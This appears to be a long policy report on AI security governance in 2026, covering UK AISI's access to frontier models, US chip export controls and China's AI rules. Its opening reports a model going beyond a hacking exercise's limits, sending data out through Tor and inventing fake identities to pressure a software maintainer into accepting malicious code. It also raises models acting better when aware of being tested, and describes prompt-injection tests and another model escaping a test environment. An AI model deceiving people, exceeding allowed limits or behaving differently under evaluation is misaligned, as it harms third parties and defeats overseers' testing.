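On 28 July 2026, AISI staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They then reviewed one hacking exercise and found the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI reported that summer. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented online identities to pressure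 the maintainer into accepting it. The code was not added to the project, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 seven weeks earlier. In October it published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of AISI's 43 runs with it. If Anthropic had found the same behaviour in its checks before release, it had not described it to customers in these terms.

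AISI admitted that its own design choices had partly enabled the episode. Its testers had deliberately left internet access on. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Newer Claude models behaved better when the two organisations investigated further, but the organisations disagree about why. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that one explanation is better training by Anthropic and the other is that the models had become more aware of being tested. Better training would mean the problem is shrinking, but if the models were more aware of being tested, good test results may be a poor guide to how they act in ordinary use. Any developer would prefer the first explanation, and without a second tester, nobody with comparable access would be arguing for the other.

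### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include international partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing the older Mythos 5, did not get the new model either.

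On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An unnamed senior American official defended the policy to Politico, but the White House did not reply to either outlet. Both companies declined to comment, and neither replied to Kelly (2026) for *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

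The request is therefore fairly well established, but it is less clear what the companies did because of it. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) goes further, saying that the White House ordered the companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but Anthropic withheld the model about two weeks before the request became public, and it had its own reasons to restrict a strong hacking model to a small group.

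On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Developers could again give AISI unreleased models without getting into trouble with Washington. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times.

The Zero Energy tests, which AISI published on 1 December, are good evidence that OpenAI was cooperating again, because they used GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, a version ordinary customers cannot get. But the results came out after the model's launch in November, so they do not prove that AISI had access before then, and they provide no information about Anthropic's newest restricted models. Neither government appears to have published the terms of the request or of the reversal.

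### Why Washington might want to go first

The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Anthropic made the same argument for a head start about Mythos in April. Each new tester also adds staff and computers that could leak the model or a description of what it can do. In Stan's account, the official does not mention leaks, but AISI's July incident makes the worry reasonable. A government that had just read about data leaving a British test system through Tor might well want to finish securing its own systems first.

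On the other hand, the developers are probably easier targets than AISI. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from AISI removes only a small part of the risk of theft. The same delay also keeps British defenders from learning what to prepare for.

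The argument also does not work for a model already on sale. Anyone with an account could use it, while AISI would lack the early copy and the reduced safeguards that make its tests informative. A short delay is easier to defend for restricted models such as Mythos 5.1.

The request at least had an end point, unlike the Pentagon's label on Anthropic. Developers could share each model once the American review was over. If the review took no longer than the 30 days allowed in the American framework, and the launch also waited for AISI, Britain would lose little. But Stan also quotes the official giving a much broader reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said Washington had treated all earlier frontier models the same way. The companies' nationality is not a threat, and it will not change when the review ends. The claim about past policy is also doubtful. AISI had tested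 Mythos Preview, and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, so at most the Americans had reviewed models first without excluding the British.

Nobody outside the two governments and the companies could check whether American systems needed more time. If the reports about CAISI are also correct, the National Cyber Director's office had stopped CAISI from publishing and Britain's AI Security Institute from getting the newest models. During those weeks, the public would have had to rely almost entirely on the developers' accounts.

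### What Parliament found missing

On 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements. Her letter is in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

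*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, praises AISI's work as invaluable but warns that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". Such cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. If AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe, the developer can release it anyway.

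The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Britain has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a release. Developers do not have to report incidents or prove that a model is safe before they launch it. The rules on how they use and contain a model internally are too weak, and so are the safeguards for open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers and clearer routes to compensation.

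The remaining gap is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, without which a power to stop releases would work badly. The American government and Anthropic fought over Fable 5 partly because they had no agreed measure of a serious jailbreak. A British minister who could halt a model but had no threshold for doing so would have the same problem.

The committee recommends legislation to fill each gap and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. The government would have to explain how these measures fit together, and ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what level of risk is acceptable. But the committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI depends on. The government's main objection is that Britain may not be able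 to pass these laws and keep that cooperation.

### Whether a law would cost Britain its access

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He told the BBC that if Britain passed such a law, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that rules are useless if there is nobody to regulate. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, adds that officials also feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

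Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. The committee itself notes that most companies building the best models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. In June the US Commerce Department cut off every British user of Anthropic's two best models within hours. AISI needs an early copy of a model, a version with weaker safeguards, and engineers willing to answer its questions. A law can require these things, but a company that complied reluctantly might hand over the ordinary version as late as the law allowed, leaving AISI worse off than before.

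Staying out of the companies' way did not protect Britain's access, which weakens his argument. Britain had no such law in September, and Washington still asked the companies to withhold their models. The wartime alliance is little reassurance either, because Congress ended atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946. Goodwill did help to repair the damage, since Narayan's lobbying apparently worked within weeks, but he had to ask for a favour and the next minister may have to do the same.

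A British law could not have prevented the September request either. No American company is likely to defy the White House over a British testing rule, least of all for a model it does not sell in Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right, but Britain probably can't do more than that. Those terms would cover a product like Claude Opus 5.5, but not Mythos 5.1 as long as Anthropic kept that model to American organisations.

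American companies have kept selling in the EU since the European Commission gained the power to inspect and fine them in August 2026, so a law does not automatically drive them out. But companies are wary of showing the Commission's AI Office too much because it is a regulator, and they would lose less by leaving Britain, which is a smaller market.

Much of the committee's list does not raise this dilemma. Britain could protect whistleblowers and require incident reports from companies that sell there without asking to see unreleased models. The Trump administration could hardly object to the principle of incident reporting, since its own AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. According to the Telegraph, Narayan was preparing a narrower measure that would tighten the duty of companies that run critical infrastructure to report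 AI-related breaches. But those companies are mostly users of AI, and the developers often know first when something goes wrong.

Parliament could start by requiring companies to give AISI access to a model no later than their first British customer gets it. A company that trusts a British bank with its model would struggle to argue that a government laboratory is too likely to leak it. A separate regulator could enforce the rule, so that engineers could discuss a model's weaknesses with AISI without talking to the people who might fine their employer. Officials think even a separate regulator might scare companies off. They may be right, but the rule would require less than AISI already gets when relations with companies are good, and it would still entitle the institute to access when relations are bad.

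### Canada as a partial hedge

Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share information about frontier models' abilities and risks, compare their testing methods and work on common standards. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

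If a developer gave a model to only one of the two institutes, the other might still learn from the results, provided the developer's terms allowed it. Two governments asking for access are also a little harder to ignore than one. But Canada cannot supply the American models that Britain lacks, and it was cut off along with everyone else in June. Some of the most sensitive information will be shared through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States.

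The partnership is more useful for keeping up expertise. Testers who lose access to new models soon fall behind, because last year's exercises become too easy and they don't know what to build next. Britain and Canada could share the cost of building harder exercises and try them out on open models, which trail closed models by some months but can be downloaded without permission.

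## American chip controls and the aim of keeping a lead over China

Before American export law took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it had held back foreign AI mainly by restricting chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, and serving it to millions of people takes more. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. Because those factories rely on American software and equipment, the US government claims the right to decide where the chips may go. Chips are also easier to control than models because each one has to be made and shipped and can't be copied over the internet.

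Officials under two presidents have said these controls are meant to keep certain military tools from China's army and to keep China behind in AI generally. Both aims were present from the start, but the second has gradually become the main one.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*) that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He was abandoning an earlier approach, which he called a "sliding scale", that required the country to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors.

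Under a sliding scale, each restriction ends once American chips are two generations ahead of the restricted ones, which can then be sold. If the aim is to keep as large a lead as possible, the restrictions have no such end point. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead because so many other technologies depend on advanced chips. He also said controls had forced Russia's army to use dishwasher chips in its equipment. To him, this showed that export controls could harm an adversary as well as prevent a particular misuse.

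Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, restricted China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and parts for supercomputers. BIS gave a narrower reason than Sullivan had, saying that China was using such technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The head of BIS, Alan Estevez, gave much the same reason that December when he restricted 36 more companies, according to *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that when BIS tightened the rules in 2023, it again described its targets as chips critical for military advantage, and expected to update the limits at least once a year.

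Even if the controls are meant only to keep chips from China's army, they have to be broad. The same chip can train a translation app or a system for picking out targets, and American officials cannot see which one a data centre in Shanghai is working on. If Chinese companies cannot refuse the army, exempting civilian buyers would defeat the purpose of the controls.

### How a chip threshold works

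BIS gives each chip a score called total processing performance. The score is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes the scores comparable.

Since October 2023, when BIS revised its rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if the chip scores 4,800 or more. The score is the number of trillion operations the chip does per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

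Once a limit is published, companies can design chips to stay under it. Nvidia made the H20 for China with a score of only about 2,400 but with very fast memory, which the score did not measure. The H20 is poor at training models but good at running them, because a chip that is answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

In January 2026, BIS added a measure of memory speed and set a second, higher pair of limits in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials review applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its processing performance score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They apply a presumption of denial to chips that reach either limit.

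| Chip | Score | Memory speed (GB per second) | Sales to China under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

The MI325X falls just under the ceiling, and the rule names it and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify. BIS gave no military reason for choosing 21,000. It seems to have set the number to fit products that officials had already decided to allow.

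### Sorting the world into tiers

In its last week, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. Each of the remaining countries got a quota equal to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Companies could build beyond the quota with a special authorisation. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that firms from the United States and certain allies could get a single authorisation for data centres around the world, while other firms had to name the locations.

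The middle group included Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India, none of which had been accused of arming China. Chips might be smuggled to China through some of these countries, but the rule also governed where the world's AI industry would be built. American cloud companies with the worldwide authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. That requirement does far more to keep the industry in America than to stop smuggling in places such as Singapore.

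The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS warned the same day that anyone using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, risked breaking American export law. BIS reasoned that the chips had probably been made with American technology and without a licence. That may be true, but buyers in countries such as Malaysia who heed the warning will most likely buy from Nvidia instead.

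The withdrawal also caused confusion about whether an older rule still applied, which requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). By then the loophole had existed for a year, and it was unclear how many chips had been shipped through it, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted.

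### Licences for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that exporting its H20 chip to China would require a licence indefinitely, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best product and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

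President Trump then agreed in December 2025 to sales of the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25% this time. It had to collect this payment indirectly, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export law forbids charging for a licence. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States first, where a new import tariff applies to them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance limits as the export rule, and the law firm Pillsbury describes how the two measures work together.

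Some of the rule's conditions concern misuse. Buyers must screen remote users of the chips, and sales for military use remain forbidden. But an exporter must also show that no American customer will wait longer for chips, and it may ship to China at most half as many chips as it has sold in the United States. BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The policy as a whole was to serve "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority".

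In August 2025, the US government agreed to allow sales of the H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The fee did not change what the chip could do, so if an H20 in a Chinese supercomputer would have endangered Americans in April, it still would have in August. Either officials had overstated the danger or they had decided that something else mattered more.

Defenders of the sales choose the second explanation, and their reasoning is coherent. If Chinese companies write their software for Nvidia's chips, they stay dependent on an American supplier, and Huawei loses customers it needs in order to improve. Selling older chips while keeping the newest at home also preserves an American lead. This policy in effect brought back the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. But it is a strategy for staying ahead in a market, and it works only if the chips are not too dangerous to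 sell.

The US government has bargained with other controls too. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, it suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Arms control also consists mostly of trading away security measures, but there each side gives up something that threatens the other. When a government gives up a restriction for money or smoother trade, its next security warning is harder to believe.

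### The rules in December 2026

Few H200s reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, told Congress that exports had been very small, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. One obstacle was that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency, though it was about to allow limited purchases to ease a shortage of training chips, as Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

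A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting them in Malaysia over the internet. In November the US government acted against this practice with a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public may comment on it afterwards.

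An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million. That equals about 760 H200s, while the largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay below the limit by splitting its work among them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its unused controls on model weights.

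BIS wrote that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI [super intelligence] models", according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In 2022, BIS named weapons and surveillance systems as the danger. In this passage, the danger is a Chinese company training a strong model, whatever the model is for. Officials can reply that a strong enough model is itself a weapon, which is plausible after Mythos, but by that reasoning a Chinese company can never show that its use is harmless.

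On 17 November Nvidia announced that it would stop selling H200s in China, although Washington still allowed the sales. The decision came days after Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive, partly over his ties to the head of a company under investigation for smuggling, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later but did not resolve the dispute over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

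Huang was back in his job by 3 December, when he testified at a Senate committee hearing called "Protecting America's AI Advantage". Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). In his written statement, Huang supported the goal of keeping America ahead, saying that it "must win" and should "always" get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He and his critics disagree about whether selling chips to China extends or shrinks the American lead.

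### How far behind China is

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents part of the evidence. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. China reports importing 75 times more Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there, so most must arrive through other countries. Many are ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers are that expensive.

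That is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it does not establish the full estimate. The public figures point to at least $11 billion of trade in 2026, which would be around 220,000 chips at eight chips per server. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Even 220,000 chips is far more than the handful of H200s that Kessler said had arrived legally by July.

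Chinese chipmakers are growing too. Kessler told Congress in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but by August 2026 James was reporting that domestic chips had taken over much of the Chinese market.

Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones throughout. In early 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023. AISI found a similar lag in hacking ability among open models, most of which are Chinese.

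Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, so these figures do not prove that the controls failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A chip shortage may also limit how many copies of its best model a country can run at once more than it limits the model's quality. But the measurable lead is well under a year, four years after Sullivan asked for the largest possible one.

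### The case that a lead makes everyone safer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this case in several essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition could then deter those adversaries militarily and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing with it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) he argued that models better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. If China did get them, he argued, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI and might take the lead.

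Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) also argues that a lead allows more caution. If two rivals are level, neither can stop to repair a model that behaves badly without falling behind. If the democracies are a few years ahead, they can build powerful AI more carefully and still be first, and they can restrain their own companies by law. Amodei also gives the restriction a rough time limit, because he expects the decisive period to fall within the several years that China will need to make advanced chips in large numbers.

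The argument for keeping a lead over China has considerable merit. Anthropic could keep Mythos from the public for two months in the spring of 2026 because nobody else was about to release an equally capable model, and software maintainers used the time to repair flaws. Denying chips to China's army, which might use them against Taiwan, is also a legitimate aim, whatever else the controls achieve. Anthropic profits when its Chinese competitors are weaker, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but does not refute it.

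*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, supports chip controls for a different purpose. They want governments to track every advanced chip, as they track enriched uranium, so that terrorists and rogue states cannot build dangerous models. But they warn against a race for dominance. A country that seemed about to achieve overwhelming AI power would frighten its rivals, who would sabotage its projects with cyberattacks or even bomb its data centres. They expect this threat to keep the great powers in check, much as nuclear weapons do. If they are right, a larger lead is safer only up to a point, after which it invites an attack, so even someone who cares only about American security should not want the lead to be as large as possible.

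### What a lead costs

A seven-month lead makes AI development safer only if companies use the time to be more careful. American companies race each other at least as hard as they race China, so holding China back gives OpenAI no extra time against Anthropic. Amodei proposes domestic law, which would slow every American company equally. But opponents of such laws often cite the race with China. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of the hundreds of bills then before state legislatures, arguing that a patchwork of rules would weaken America against China. It also wanted to keep training on copyrighted material, and wrote that if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". China's laxer rules may put American firms at a real disadvantage. But if those firms can keep their lead only by escaping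 regulation, the lead can't also allow America to regulate them without falling behind.

Amodei's time limit is also less firm than it looks. He wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead might become a "durable advantage", because AI can help to build better AI. If so, the controls would continue after the decisive period, because the leading country would have even more to protect.

The controls also encourage Chinese buyers to find other suppliers. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) suggests that they may be giving Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large home market without Nvidia, which subsidies never could. This is an investor's column, and it leaves room for doubt about cause and effect. Beijing was spending heavily on its own chips years before 2022, and this year it kept H200s out itself. The controls have probably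 sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway. Even so, this makes them less effective, because once Huawei can supply the Chinese market, Washington will have little left to withhold.

The controls also burden people who have nothing to do with China. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries after the November rule, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order.

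A government that says it wants to stay ahead will find it hard to persuade its rival that a safety rule is meant only for safety. Any agreement to limit dangerous training would need a way to check where chips are and what they are being used for. American legislators have proposed location checks on exported chips to catch smugglers, and Nvidia has built software that can check a chip's location. To the Chinese government, such checks look like surveillance, and its regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible back doors in the H20 chip.

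So far this distrust has not made cooperation impossible. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Sullivan himself later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the right policy is to "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively so that it does not become a conflict. The channel is a modest step, however, and it will be tested when one side proposes a limit that also favors its own lead.

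### An American tester of Chinese models

CAISI has the same mixture of aims. When Lutnick created it from the former US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also gave the center national security tasks. Besides testing American models and promoting American dominance of international standards, it was to assess adversaries' models and look for back doors and foreign influence in them.

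CAISI published its first large comparison in September 2025, testing three versions of DeepSeek's models against several American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the American models did better, especially at software engineering and hacking. In one experiment, the evaluators planted malicious instructions in material that models read while working as agents. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on the American models. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

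Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused CAISI of turning ordinary engineering weaknesses into a security scare. He pointed out that CAISI had found no back door or data theft, and that someone who runs an open model on their own computer sends nothing to China. The jailbreak result also matters less than it seems, because a determined criminal can remove an open model's safeguards altogether.

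The hijacking result is still valuable, because a company that lets an agent read its email needs to know how easily a stranger's message can take the agent over, wherever the model comes from. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test. That makes CAISI's case against DeepSeek easier to verify than the Commerce Department's case against Fable 5. The slant is in the context of the measurements rather than the measurements themselves, since CAISI's mandate includes American dominance and gives it more reason to publish bad results for a Chinese model than for an American one.

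### Whether anyone can review a security claim

International trade law has a test for national security claims, at least on paper. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids bans and quotas on exports. Article XXI makes an exception for any action a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in other goods meant for a military establishment, or is taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations".

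The dispute is over the word "considers". The United States argues that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies, and that a WTO panel can only take note of the claim. There is some precedent for this view. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls aimed at the Soviet bloc, and the other members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one.

A WTO panel disagreed in 2019 in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. The panel decided that a country may largely define its own security interests but must do so in good faith, and that a panel can check objectively whether there is an emergency. Political or economic differences alone do not count as an emergency, and the measure must have a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia passed this test because it was in a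 widely known armed conflict with Ukraine. The ruling showed that review need not stop a country from protecting itself.

The United States rejected that interpretation, and did so again in December 2022, when panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. That month, China filed a complaint about the October 2022 chip rules. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO, and no panel has ruled on the complaint. A ruling might not change much, because the losing country could appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has no judges left after years of the United States blocking appointments.

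The 2019 test is still useful for judging the chip controls. A ban on chips for the Chinese army fits the category of military supplies. A ban on chips for ByteDance would probably have to count as a response to an emergency, and American lawyers could cite China's threats against Taiwan and its hacking of American infrastructure. They would have more trouble defending the H200 rules, because a panel would ask what kind of emergency allows the sale of a chip once the seller has paid 25%, and why the number sold to China should depend on how many Americans have bought.

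When negotiators drafted the security exception in 1947, an American delegate said it had to allow real security measures without being so broad that countries would use security as a pretext for "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

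## China: security as a reason for state direction of AI

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, complained in September 2026 that certain countries were holding back others' technology in the name of "safeguarding national security". He listed methods including company blacklists and technology controls, according to *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary of his essay published by the Chinese finance site JRJ. He clearly meant the United States. But his own government cites security to justify controlling more of the AI industry than Washington does, including what chatbots may say, which chips companies buy and who may acquire those companies.

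### Clearance before release

China's Interim Measures have governed generative AI since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, enforces them together with other departments. Anyone who offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must register it first, and that covers practically every chatbot. The measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or promotes discrimination, among much else.

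Before registering, the developer must carry out a security assessment or hire someone to do it. A technical standard from February 2024, which later rules build on, sets the pass marks. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of sensitive but permitted questions, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all discussion of Chinese politics. Officials then review the results and can test the model with their own questions.

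The Cyberspace Administration had registered 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model only has to record the app with a local office, and companies had recorded 955 apps this way.

This is fairer in one respect than the American procedure of June 2026, because a Chinese developer can read the test requirements in advance. But the public notices list only the services that passed, so outsiders cannot tell which models failed or why. The tests also mostly measure what a model says, so a model that could break into a power company's network might pass easily if its answers about politics were acceptable.

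### Who holds the five powers

| Power | Who holds it in China |
|---|---|
| To get information | The developer, and the Cyberspace Administration, which can demand an account of the training data and algorithms |
| To test | The developer, assessors it hires and the administration; for open models, anyone with enough computing power |
| To publish findings | The administration, which publishes a list of registered services without test results; researchers, within the limits of censorship |
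| To decide who may use a model | The developer, though the Chinese public may use it only after registration |
| To stop a release | The administration, for services offered to the public in mainland China |

The Interim Measures do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Lawyers in Europe are arguing over the same gap in the EU's AI Act.

Independent bodies in China can publish some criticism. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, compares the risks of leading Chinese and foreign models on a public website. Chinese standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments and anticipate that outside researchers will audit open models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. A Chinese institute also could not publish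 a study of how well chatbots hide the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, even though the state wants chatbots to hide them.

Foreigners can fill part of this gap because many Chinese models are open. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got round the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Chinese government could not have blocked the test by refusing access, since anyone can download the model.

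### Steering without ownership

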